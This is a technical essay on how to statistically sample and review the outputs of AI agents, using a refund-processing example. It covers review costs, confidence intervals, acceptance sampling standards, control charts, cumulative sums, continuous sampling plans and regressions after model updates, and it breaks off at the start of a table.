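The 2025 paper on *GDPval*, the benchmark in which experts compared work from their own occupations, includes a well-known calculation of review costs. It models an expert who asks an AI system for a draft, reviews it and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. According to Lijo's restatement of the figures, an expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

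If the expert accepts only those 39% and redoes the rest, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excluded time for review and repair.

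The calculation may overstate the repair work needed, because an expert can often correct a draft instead of starting again, and a draft may be usable without being better than the expert's work. Lijo therefore calculates a range. If every draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, so the work could go at most 3.56 times as fast. With a newer model whose drafts were acceptable 80% of the time, the work would go about 2.1 times as fast under the original assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer misses nothing, so it understates the cost of AI-assisted work.

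The limit is lower for harder refund cases. An employee takes 15 minutes to handle one and a reviewer takes 6 minutes to check the agent's work, so with full review the same staff can complete at most 2.5 times as many cases. Ahuja (2026) generalizes this in *The Checking Problem*. An AI tool can be worthwhile even with full review if checking takes much less effort than producing the work, as when the tool copies fixed fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision.

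Ahuja also measured how much output people would have to check in six kinds of financial document work to leave errors in no more than 1% of individual answers. When the output included no indication of confidence, reviewers had to check 100% because they had no basis for skipping anything. When it included citations and confidence levels, the share fell to 49%, and 17 of 20 combinations of task and model met the target. Adding a second pass, in which the tool checked its own work, reduced the share to 44%, but it took almost twice as long as the single pass with citations, and only 16 of 20 combinations met the target.

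These savings depend on the task. When the tools summarised long financial filings, their stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the other documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

An additional AI check can also cost more than it saves. In another of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote financial briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. The final briefs had no errors under either arrangement across the 20 sets of filings tested, so the review had no benefit on these tasks.

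A human review takes longer when it covers more. Chohlas-Wood reports times from a US state that checks food benefit cases before payment. Experienced caseworkers needed less than 5 minutes per case to check only the household's income, but about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

A narrower check can cost less overall even if it catches fewer errors. Suppose a refund reviewer checks only the amount and the payment history, which takes 3 minutes, costs $2 and catches half of all errors. At a 3% error rate, checking every case this way costs $10,000 a week, including the cost of missed errors, compared with $10,400 for the full 6-minute review. Above an error rate of about 3.3%, the full review is cheaper because the extra errors missed by the quick check cost more than the reviewer time it saves.

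## How many outputs to review

The refund company estimated its 3% error rate from a sample, and the break-even rate for full review is only half a percentage point lower. The reliability of the estimate depends on how many cases the reviewers read and how they chose them.

### The number matters more than the percentage

Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong and a company reviews a random 5% of them. In a batch of 2,000 outputs, reviewers read 100 and have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 errors. In a batch of 200, they read 10 and have a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two errors.

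The number of reviews also determines how precisely a sample measures the error rate. Estimates from random samples scatter around the true rate, and the standard error is the typical size of this scatter. For an error rate p and n reviews from a batch of N outputs:

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The batch size appears only in the second factor, which stays close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the batch. The table compares a 10% sample with a fixed sample of 200 at an error rate of 3%.

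| Outputs in the batch | Cost of a 10% sample | Standard error, 10% sample | Standard error, 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $200 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 2,000 | $800 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 20,000 | $8,000 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 200,000 | $80,000 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

A fixed percentage gives too few reviews in small batches and may give far more than necessary in large ones. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post for software teams, rightly criticises flat percentages but reverses which batches get too few reviews and which get too many.

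The second factor applies only to questions about the batch itself. Even if reviewers read all 2,000 cases and missed nothing, they would know only that week's error rate. If an agent had a steady 3% error rate, its weekly error count would still vary by chance, falling between 45 and 75 in most weeks. To predict next week's rate, the company should leave the second factor out.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested partial review on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, 80.5% of which GPT-5.5 had answered correctly. The study simulated thousands of reviews, each sampling the model's more and less confident answers in proportion to their numbers. With 200 answers per sample, the estimates of accuracy typically missed the true figure by about 2.5 percentage points. At a 3% error rate, the typical miss would be smaller, about 1.2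 points, but still large relative to the rate itself.

### The chance of finding at least one error

A randomly chosen output is correct with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 reviews at a 1% error rate, this is 63%. The 64% above is slightly higher because reviewers never draw the same output twice from the batch.

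Reviewers also have to notice the error. If they catch 80% of errors, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.8p)^n.

| Random reviews | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 15% | 38% |
| 100 | 8% | 55% | 91% |
| 300 | 21% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |

The refund company tolerates critical errors, such as double payments, in 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a weekly sample of 200 cases has about an 18% chance of including one. Code that blocks double payments protects against them much better than a larger sample would.

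A sample can also miss a rare kind of case that the agent always gets wrong. If four of the 2,000 weekly cases involve gift cards and the agent mishandles all four, a random 10% sample contains none of them in about two weeks out of three.

### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers who never miss an error find none in n cases, the upper limit for the true error rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were p, the reviewers would find no errors with probability (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3.

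After 300 reviews without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At any higher rate, a sample of 300 would be free of errors less than 5% of the time. After 30 reviews without an error, the limit is about 10%, or 200 wrong refunds a week.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an unreliable agent could easily produce one. At a 3% error rate, 20 random cases contain no errors 54% of the time. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, they would find none in 62% of such samples.

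Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For agent output, the catch rate (the share of errors that reviewers find) measures thoroughness. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean reviews is 3/(0.8n), so 300 clean reviews support a rate below 1.25%, and a limit of 1% takes 375. Showing that critical errors are below 0.1% would take about 3,750 clean reviews, or almost 19 weeks at 200 a week.

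A clean result is very weak evidence if the check catches few errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on agents that handle transactions for real customers. The check reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. If a check catches a fifth of errors, 300 clean results support only the claim that the error rate is below 5%. If the catch rate is unknown, they don't support any upper limit on the error rate.

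### A range for the error rate

When reviewers do find errors, the company should report a range for the error rate as well as a single figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works poorly for rare errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval shrinks to zero width when a sample contains no errors, which falsely suggests certainty.

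The method also fails in less extreme cases. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook 95% intervals from 100 test questions included the true rate 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, looked at success rates close to 100%, where errors are rare. With fewer than 50 observations, the intervals often included the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

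The Wilson interval avoids most of these problems. For x errors in n reviews, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula in effect adds about two errors and two correct outputs to the sample, so the interval keeps a sensible width even when x is zero.

For the earlier example of 5 errors in 200 random refund cases, the textbook interval runs from 0.3% to 4.7%, and the Wilson interval from 1.1% to 5.7%. Both intervals are for the rate of errors that reviewers notice. Dividing the Wilson limits by the catch rate of 0.8 gives 1.3% to 7.1% for the true error rate, with a point estimate of 3.1%.

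The main alternative is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which includes the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider. For 5 errors in 200, it runs from 0.8% to 5.7%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend it because they would rather review slightly too much than too little. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and prefer Wilson or a Bayesian method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data. Anglin finds both the exact and Wilson intervals acceptable. For the refund company, the choice hardly matters because their upper limits are almost the same.

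The catch rate matters more. If it could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the estimate itself could be anywhere from 2.8% to 3.6%, before any allowance for chance. Reviewers may also fail correct cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in this report's terms is

true error rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate)

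Without false alarms, this is the same as dividing by the catch rate.

### The sample needed for a chosen precision

To plan a sample, the company turns the formula for the standard error around. For a margin of plus or minus m at 95% confidence, and an expected error rate p:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

If a company expects an error rate of about 2% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, it needs 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.01², or about 750 reviews. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the company wants to know only the rate in one batch of 2,000 outputs, about 550 reviews are enough with the one-point margin.

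Missed errors increase the number, because the company has to divide the observed rate, and its margin, by the catch rate.

| Expected error rate | ±1 point, no errors missed | ±1 point, 80% caught | ±0.5 point, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 480 | 1,910 |
| 2% | 750 | 950 | 3,780 |
| 3% | 1,120 | 1,410 | 5,620 |
| 5% | 1,820 | 2,300 | 9,220 |

These figures use the textbook approximation, which is good enough for planning samples of this size. They depend on a guess at the error rate, made before the review. Klie and colleagues warn that a sample planned for a low rate is too small if the true rate is higher. The company can start with a few hundred reviews and use the upper end of the resulting interval for the error rate to plan the rest.

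The refund company needs unusually high precision because its estimate is close to the break-even rate of 2.5%. Four weeks of sampling found 19 errors in 800 reviews, and the corrected Wilson interval still runs from 1.9% to 4.6%. The company would need about 5,600 reviews, or 28 weeks at 200 a week, to distinguish an error rate of 3% from 2.5%.

It could instead review everything for three weeks, a total of 6,000 reviews. If the true error rate is 3%, full review is cheaper than no review anyway. If the rate is 2%, the three weeks will cost about $4,800 more than no review. For an agent with an error rate of 8%, 200 reviews would normally be enough to decide.

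### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Sometimes a company only needs to decide whether to release a batch or review it in full, without knowing the error rate. For this decision it can use an acceptance plan, which sets how many outputs to review and how many errors are enough to reject the whole batch.

Manufacturers and the US military developed such plans in the first half of the twentieth century, and companies now usually take them from standard tables. The international standard is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, and its US counterpart is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. ISO published the third edition of its standard in January 2026 and says it applies to records and administrative procedures as well as to goods.

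The user first chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest acceptable average error rate. The batch size then determines the number of reviews, which grows much more slowly than the batch. At the usual inspection level, QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) lists 32 reviews for a batch of 200, 125 for a batch of 2,000 and 315 for a batch of 20,000.

For 2,000 refund cases and an AQL of 1%, the plan is to review 125 random cases, accept the batch if reviewers find three errors or fewer, and otherwise reject it. The chance of acceptance is the binomial probability of finding at most three errors in 125 reviews. Plotting this probability against the error rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, tabulated here for reviewers who catch every error and for those who catch 80%.

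| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, all errors caught | Chance of acceptance, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 96% | 98% |
| 2% | 76% | 86% |
| 3% | 48% | 65% |
| 4% | 26% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% | 26% |
| 8% | 1% | 4% |

A plan can lead to two kinds of mistaken decision. The US standards agency NIST calls the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a batch of unacceptable quality the consumer's risk. If the company considers 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable, and reviewers catch everything, the producer's risk is 4% and the consumer's risk is 12%. (Tables based on the Poisson distribution, which counts errors rather than wrong cases, put the second figure at 13%.)

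With an 80% catch rate, the consumer's risk more than doubles, to 26%. The company can correct for this by dividing the sample size by the catch rate. If it reviews 156 cases and still rejects at four errors, the chances of acceptance return to about 96% at a 1% error rate and 13% at 5%.

A batch accepted under an AQL of 1% can have more than 1% errors. Under US inspection rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, plans accept batches exactly at the AQL about 95% of the time, so the AQL mainly protects the producer from unfair rejections. A batch with three times the acceptable error rate has about an even chance of passing, or better if reviewers miss errors.

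After rejecting a batch, people correct the four errors and then review the remaining cases, under the approach that tianpan.co recommends for agents. For the refund company, this means reviewing another 1,875 cases at a cost of $7,500. If the true error rate is 5%, reviewers catch 75 more errors and prevent $15,000 of losses, so wrongly accepting the batch costs the company $7,500. If the rate is 1%, they prevent only $3,000 of losses, so wrongly rejecting it costs $4,500. At 3%, where the plan is about equally likely to accept or reject the batch, wrongly accepting it costs $1,500.

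These savings depend on the error rate varying between batches, as it might after a change to the agent's instructions. If the rate is a steady 3%, a week with six errors in its sample has, on average, no more errors among its unreviewed cases than a week with none. An acceptance plan would then accept some weeks and reject others by chance, and Deming's rule of reviewing all or none would be cheaper.

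### How much acceptance plans save

Klie and colleagues compared acceptance plans with confidence intervals for data annotation, in which people label examples for training or testing AI models. A reviewer checks a sample of the labels, much as a refund reviewer checks cases. The team notes that annotation projects often choose sample sizes without statistical justification, and often choose samples that are too small. For a batch of 1,000 labels with a 5% error rate, reviewing 100 labels gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and reviewing 200 gives a margin of about 2.75 points.

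The team defined two sets of requirements. The strict set requires a plan to accept a batch with 1% errors at least 99% of the time and a batch with 3% errors at most 10% of the time. The relaxed set requires a plan to accept a batch with 2% errors at least 95% of the time and a batch with 5% errors at most 20% of the time. The confidence intervals had margins of one percentage point for the strict set and two for the relaxed set.

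The researchers then simulated reviews of two public datasets whose errors earlier studies had counted. In IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, 2.0% of the labels were wrong. In CoNLL 2003, which contains sentences with names marked in them, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. The table gives the average number of items reviewed. In the sequential plan, the reviewer decides after every item whether to accept, reject or continue, up to a fixed maximum.

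| Dataset and requirements | Confidence interval | Single sample | Sequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |

Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance plans can cut sample sizes by up to half, but the savings in the table vary. Under the relaxed requirements, a single-sample plan saved almost nothing for CoNLL 2003 and needed more reviews than the interval for IMDB. Sequential plans saved the most, particularly for CoNLL 2003, where the error rate was so far above the limits that reviewers could stop early. Under the strict requirements, IMDB took longer because its error rate lay between the two limits, and the plans accepted some samples and rejected others.

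The comparison also depends on the margins the team chose and the error rate it assumed when planning the intervals. The table uses the lower of two assumed rates. With the higher one, the strict IMDB interval would need 1,993 reviews. An interval also gives an estimate of the error rate, which an acceptance plan doesn't. If the refund company stopped after the fourth error, its estimate would be poor, so it may prefer to finish all 125 reviews. Klie and colleagues follow similar textbook advice for plans with two samples and always complete the first sample.

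These results come from calculations and simulations that assume the reviewer catches every error. The team had not yet tested the plans in a real annotation project.

### When errors come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each review adds independent information. If the agent makes a consistent error with sale goods, two sale cases are likely to be both right or both wrong, so reviewing the second adds little.

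This doesn't invalidate a random sample of individual cases from one week, because every case still has the same chance of selection. But it matters when reviewers pick cases in groups, such as all the cases from one hour or one seller. Anglin uses a standard formula for the loss of precision, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of cases per group, and ρ is the share of total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups don't differ and 1 if all cases in a group have the same result. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect.

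Suppose a refund reviewer checks 50 consecutive cases at each of four times in the week, and the correlation between cases in the same group (ρ) is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49, or 5.9, so the 200 reviews give about as much information as 34 independent ones. Anglin's correction for a small number of groups reduces this to about 13. With 100 groups of two cases each, the figure would be about 180 before that correction.

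In real data, ignoring groups can make the standard error much too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with related questions, such as several questions about one text. The corrected standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large as those that ignored the groups. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as losing eight of every nine reviews. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the average ratio ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, depending on how similar the questions in a group were.

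Groups also limit how well one week's sample predicts the next week's error rate. If an agent consistently makes an error on sale goods, and these rise from 2% of cases this week to 20% after a holiday sale, the overall error rate will rise sharply, however precisely the company measured the old one.

### Batches that mix workflows

ISO intends its standard for a series of batches from one producer and one production process, and requires users with several processes to apply it to each one separately. For agents, this means sampling refund decisions separately from, say, address changes or product descriptions. The same reasoning can apply to different kinds of case within one workflow.

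The refund company's simple cases have a 1% error rate and its harder cases have a 6% error rate, for an average of 3% across the mixed batch. At that rate, the plan of 125 reviews accepts the batch about half the time, assuming perfect reviewers. Accepting the batch releases the 800 harder cases with their 48 errors, while rejecting it sends the 1,200 simple cases, most of them correct, to full review.

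For batches of 800 and 1,200, the standard's plan at the same AQL is to review 80 cases from each and reject any batch with three or more errors in its sample. Under this plan, the simple cases pass 95% of the time and the harder ones 13% of the time. The company pays for 160 reviews instead of 125, or $140 more a week, and makes the right decision for both groups much more often.

Each group needs its own sample, so splitting a batch too finely leaves too few reviews per group. With 20 groups and 200 reviews, the company would read ten cases per group, and ten clean reviews can't rule out an error rate of 25%.

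### Samples that aren't random

A larger sample doesn't correct for biased selection. Suppose reviewers find 5 errors in 200 of the week's 2,000 cases. Without an assumption about the other 1,800, the week's error rate could be anywhere from 0.25%, if all of those are correct, to 90.25%, if all are wrong. Choi and colleagues derive such limits to show what reviewers can conclude from the reviewed outputs alone. Reviewers can justify a much narrower confidence interval only if they select cases at random.

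Reviewers can bias a sample without meaning to. They may open the first 200 cases on Monday, choose short ones to meet a target, or replace a case whose delivery record won't load with one that is easier to check. The cases they skip may have a different error rate from the ones they review. To avoid this, software should draw random case numbers from the full list of completed cases, and reviewers should keep every selected case, marking it "unable to tell" if necessary.

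Reviewers can still examine suspicious cases if they keep those results separate from the random sample's. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an audit of an automated program that checked claims in memos written by AI agents. A simple screen flagged 22 of 500 claims that the program had marked as verified, and the researchers reviewed those along with 120 drawn at random from the remaining 478. They report the two groups separately because combining them would overstate the error rate.

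The refund company can do the same with its flagged cases. To get one overall figure, it has to weight each group by its share of all cases, as described in the later discussion of unequal sampling.

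## How often to sample and when to change the rate

An acceptance plan is used to judge one batch, but an agent's error rate can change on any day, and the damage then depends on how soon somebody notices. The number of wrong outputs is roughly the outputs per day, times the error rate, times the days until discovery.

Suppose the refund company has corrected its agent's instructions and the error rate has fallen from 3% to 1%. This is below the break-even rate of 2.5%, so the company now reads only 100 random cases a week, which costs $400. One Monday morning, an update raises the error rate to 5%. At 400 cases per working day, the agent gets 20 refunds wrong each day and 100 each week. Assume at first that reviewers notice every error in the cases they read.

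### One sample a week or some reviews every day

The company could read its 100 cases on Friday afternoon or 20 cases at the end of each day. Either way, it treats four errors since Monday as an alarm.

| End of | Wrong refunds so far | Chance of an alarm by then, 100 reviews on Friday | Chance of an alarm by then, 20 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 0% | 2% |
| Tuesday | 40 | 0% | 14% |
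| Wednesday | 60 | 0% | 35% |
| Thursday | 80 | 0% | 57% |
| Friday | 100 | 74% | 74% |

Reviewing cases daily takes the same amount of work as reviewing them weekly and often raises the alarm a day or more earlier. It doesn't cause more false alarms, because by Friday reviewers have counted the errors in 100 cases either way.

The gain is largest for severe failures. If a broken tool makes half of all refunds wrong, about 10 of Monday's 20 reviewed cases will contain errors. The company then discovers the problem after 200 wrong refunds instead of 1,000.

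One remaining weakness is that the count restarts every Monday, so when a rise begins on a Thursday, reviewers complete only 40 reviews before the restart. A running total of the latest 100 reviews avoids this but produces somewhat more false alarms.

### A control chart

A control chart plots each sample's result against a limit that a stable process rarely crosses, usually three standard deviations from the average. At a 1% error rate, samples of 100 contain one error on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so the limit is just under four errors.

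Four or more errors occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chart gives an alarm in 74% of weeks. In the other 26%, the company waits another week while the agent gets about 100 more refunds wrong.

With an alarm at three errors, the company would catch the rise in its first week 88% of the time, but it would have a false alarm in 8% of weeks, about four times a year. This may be acceptable if the first response is cheap, such as reading another 200 cases for $800.

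When reviewers miss errors, the alarm takes longer to trigger. If they catch 80% of errors, a rise in the error rate to 5% looks to them like a rise to 4%, and the weekly chance of finding the four errors that trigger an alarm falls from 74% to 57%.

### Cumulative sums

Control charts are slow to show small rises in the error rate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, says that adding warning rules makes these charts more sensitive but sharply increases false alarms. It recommends charts that combine past results instead of judging each sample alone.

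One of these is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Each week, the company adds the number of errors to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, it sets the score to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, puts the best allowance halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect. To detect a rise from one error per sample to two, the company would set the allowance at 1.5.

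Suppose the company sets the alarm at a score of 3, and reviewers find 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3 errors in five successive weeks. The scores for those weeks are 0, 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, so the alarm comes in the fifth week. The ordinary chart raises no alarm, because no single week reaches four errors.

The table compares the two methods, starting from a score of zero.

| Error rate | Average weeks to an alarm, control chart | Average weeks to an alarm, cumulative sum |
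|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 54 | 54 |
| 2% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum detects the small rise faster and the large one slightly more slowly. Statisticians often describe a bigger advantage. For example, SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 estimate that a cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. The advantage is smaller here because the refund company accepts a false alarm about once in 54 samples, and it grows when a company wants false alarms to be much rarer.

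The company can use both charts on the same reviews, although it will get false alarms from both. A rise to 2% leaves the error rate below break-even, so it doesn't justify full review. But it still causes 20 more wrong refunds a week, which cost $4,000, and finding the cause may be cheap.

### Sequential tests

A reviewer can use a sequential test to answer a specific question, such as whether an update has raised the error rate from 1% to 5%. As with the sequential plans for accepting batches, the reviewer can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

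The reviewer keeps a running number, starting at 1, that measures how strongly the results favor a 5% error rate over a 1% rate. Each error multiplies the number by five, because an error is five times as likely at a 5% rate. Each correct case multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The reviewer concludes that the rate is 5% if the number reaches 19, or 1% if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of either mistake at about 5%.

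Reviewers can conclude that the error rate is 5% rather than 1% after three errors in the first 48 cases, or that it is 1% after 72 correct cases in a row. The test takes about 64 reviews on average if the rate is 5% and 107 if it is 1%. A fixed sample with a similar risk of a wrong conclusion needs 181.

The limits have to allow for repeated checking. If a reviewer calculates an ordinary 95% interval every evening and stops at the first alarming result, the chance of a false alarm will be much higher than 5%. A cumulative-sum chart works like a sequential test that restarts whenever the evidence favours the normal rate, so it suits permanent monitoring.

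### A schedule from launch to routine sampling

A new agent has no track record, so the company should begin by reviewing all of its output, before payment if possible. The company could reduce review once a 95% interval for the error rate lies entirely below the break-even rate.

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, 600 reviews with at most five recorded errors would meet this condition. But the agent settles 600 cases in a day and a half, and that period may not include month-end claims or returns after a sale. The schedule below therefore requires two weeks.

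| Stage | Reviews | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | All 2,000 cases a week for at least two weeks | At most 62 recorded errors in 4,000 cases |
| Transition | 80 random cases a day for four weeks | No week with nine or more recorded errors |
| Routine | 20 random cases a day | A long record without a confirmed alarm |
| Minimum | 10 random cases a day | None: the company never goes lower |

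An agent with a true error rate of 1% would produce about 32 recorded errors during the launch stage, so it would pass easily. The company should apply the conditions to simple and harder cases separately.

The minimum depends on how often the company expects the error rate to jump. The next table again assumes a rise from 1% to 5% and reviewers who miss nothing, with the alarm set so that false alarms occur in less than 2% of weeks.

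| Reviews a week | Weekly cost | Errors that cause an alarm | Chance of an alarm in the first week | Average wrong refunds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 | 2 | 26% | 379 |
| 50 | $200 | 3 | 46% | 218 |
| 100 | $400 | 4 | 74% | 135 |
| 200 | $800 | 6 | 94% | 107 |

Going from 50 to 100 reviews a week costs $200 more a week, or $100 after subtracting the losses the extra reviews prevent at a 1% error rate. If the error rate jumps, the larger sample avoids about $13,000 of additional losses, so it pays for itself if such jumps happen more than once in about 130 weeks. Going from 100 to 200 pays for itself only if they happen more than once in about 22 weeks. A company that expects one jump a year should therefore keep reviewing 100 cases a week and use the lower minimum only for a very stable agent.

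### Review rates in practice

Some organizations choose their review rate without such a calculation. Prove AI, which sells tools for auditing AI, writes that the number of invoices accounts payable departments check usually depends on how many the staff have time for, and that the error rate the sample may miss often isn't written down. Prove AI gives no survey data for this, but a reviewer of a company's controls can easily ask for both numbers.

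A study cited on tianpan.co found that 61% of the code changes agents had submitted to popular open-source projects had no recorded review. Other agents were the only reviewers for most of the rest.

### Switching rules in the standard tables

Standard acceptance tables include rules for changing the amount of inspection. *Tightened* inspection holds a batch to a stricter standard, and *reduced* inspection uses smaller samples. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets these rules.

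| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass with few errors in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting batches | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

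After a stop, sampling can resume only once the producer has corrected the cause, and it resumes at the tightened level. The international standard has similar rules but uses a running score to decide when to switch to reduced inspection. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the score has to reach 30.

These rules react slowly when a batch covers a week. Under the 125-review plan, a batch with 5% errors fails 88% of the time. Two failures take at least two weeks, during which the agent gets 200 refunds wrong, and a stop takes at least seven weeks. Unlike a factory, the refund company can't hold back a failed batch, because it has already paid the customers. The company should therefore act on the first failure and use the switching rules mainly to decide when to return to lighter review.

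The 2026 edition of the ISO standard also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches once the producer and the product have qualified. If reviewers skip an agent's weekly batch, they can't notice a change that week, so a smaller sample every day is usually safer.

### Dodge's continuous plan

The statistician Harold Dodge published a plan in 1943 for goods that arrive one after another instead of in batches. Inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number of good ones in a row. They then check only a fraction at random, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a bad one. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average share of items inspected as

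F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

where f is the sampling fraction, i is the required number of good items in a row, and p is the error rate. The table uses 100 correct outputs and a sampling fraction of one in ten. It assumes that reviewers notice and correct every error they see.

| Error rate | Share reviewed | Errors left after review, as a share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.4% |
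| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% |

The review rate rises with the error rate even if nobody knows the error rate. When the error rate jumps to 5% during the sampling phase, reviewers find an error after 200 outputs on average. The refund company processes that many in half a day and makes about 10 wrong refunds in that time, far fewer than it would make before finding an error with a sample of 100 a week. But at a 1% error rate, the plan requires about 466 reviews a week, which cost $1,860 instead of $400.

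Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection the plan's weakest point because it makes the workload change often. At a 1% error rate, the refund company would switch to full review almost twice a week, for an average of 173 cases each time. The company would therefore need reviewers who can drop other work at short notice.

Dodge and Torrey proposed two changes to the original plan in 1951. In the first, inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second bad item soon after the first. The limit is usually the same number of sampled items as the number of consecutive good items the original plan requires. This tolerates isolated errors but reacts more slowly to a sudden change. To react faster, inspectors using the second version also check the next four items after a bad one, and return to full inspection at once if any of them is bad. Lieberman and Solomon added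 further levels in 1955, so that the sampling fraction keeps falling while the results stay good.

In the table, the share of outputs still wrong after review never exceeds about 1.1%, but this limit assumes a steady error rate. If the rate could rise at the worst possible moments, the limit would be 8.2%. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this case unrealistic, since it would take an "evil demon" who knew when inspectors weren't looking. There is no such limit if reviewers miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors and the true error rate is 5%, about 1.5% of outputs would still be wrong, and that share keeps growing as the agent gets worse.

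### How behaviour shifts after an update

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at work that the old one did correctly. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models rate how well a text answers a search query, changing the model version but not the prompts. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human ratings on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% with one prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with another.

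An average can also hide changes in individual cases. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. Repeated runs of related Gemini models gave almost identical averages, so chance doesn't explain the differences between versions.

After a model update, a company can use signals from the model, such as its confidence, to choose extra cases for review. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested how well such signals predict which cases an update has broken in small open models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions more often helped with harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task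 and update.

Changes around the model can affect output quality as much as the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding agent worse.

| Change | Period | Effect |
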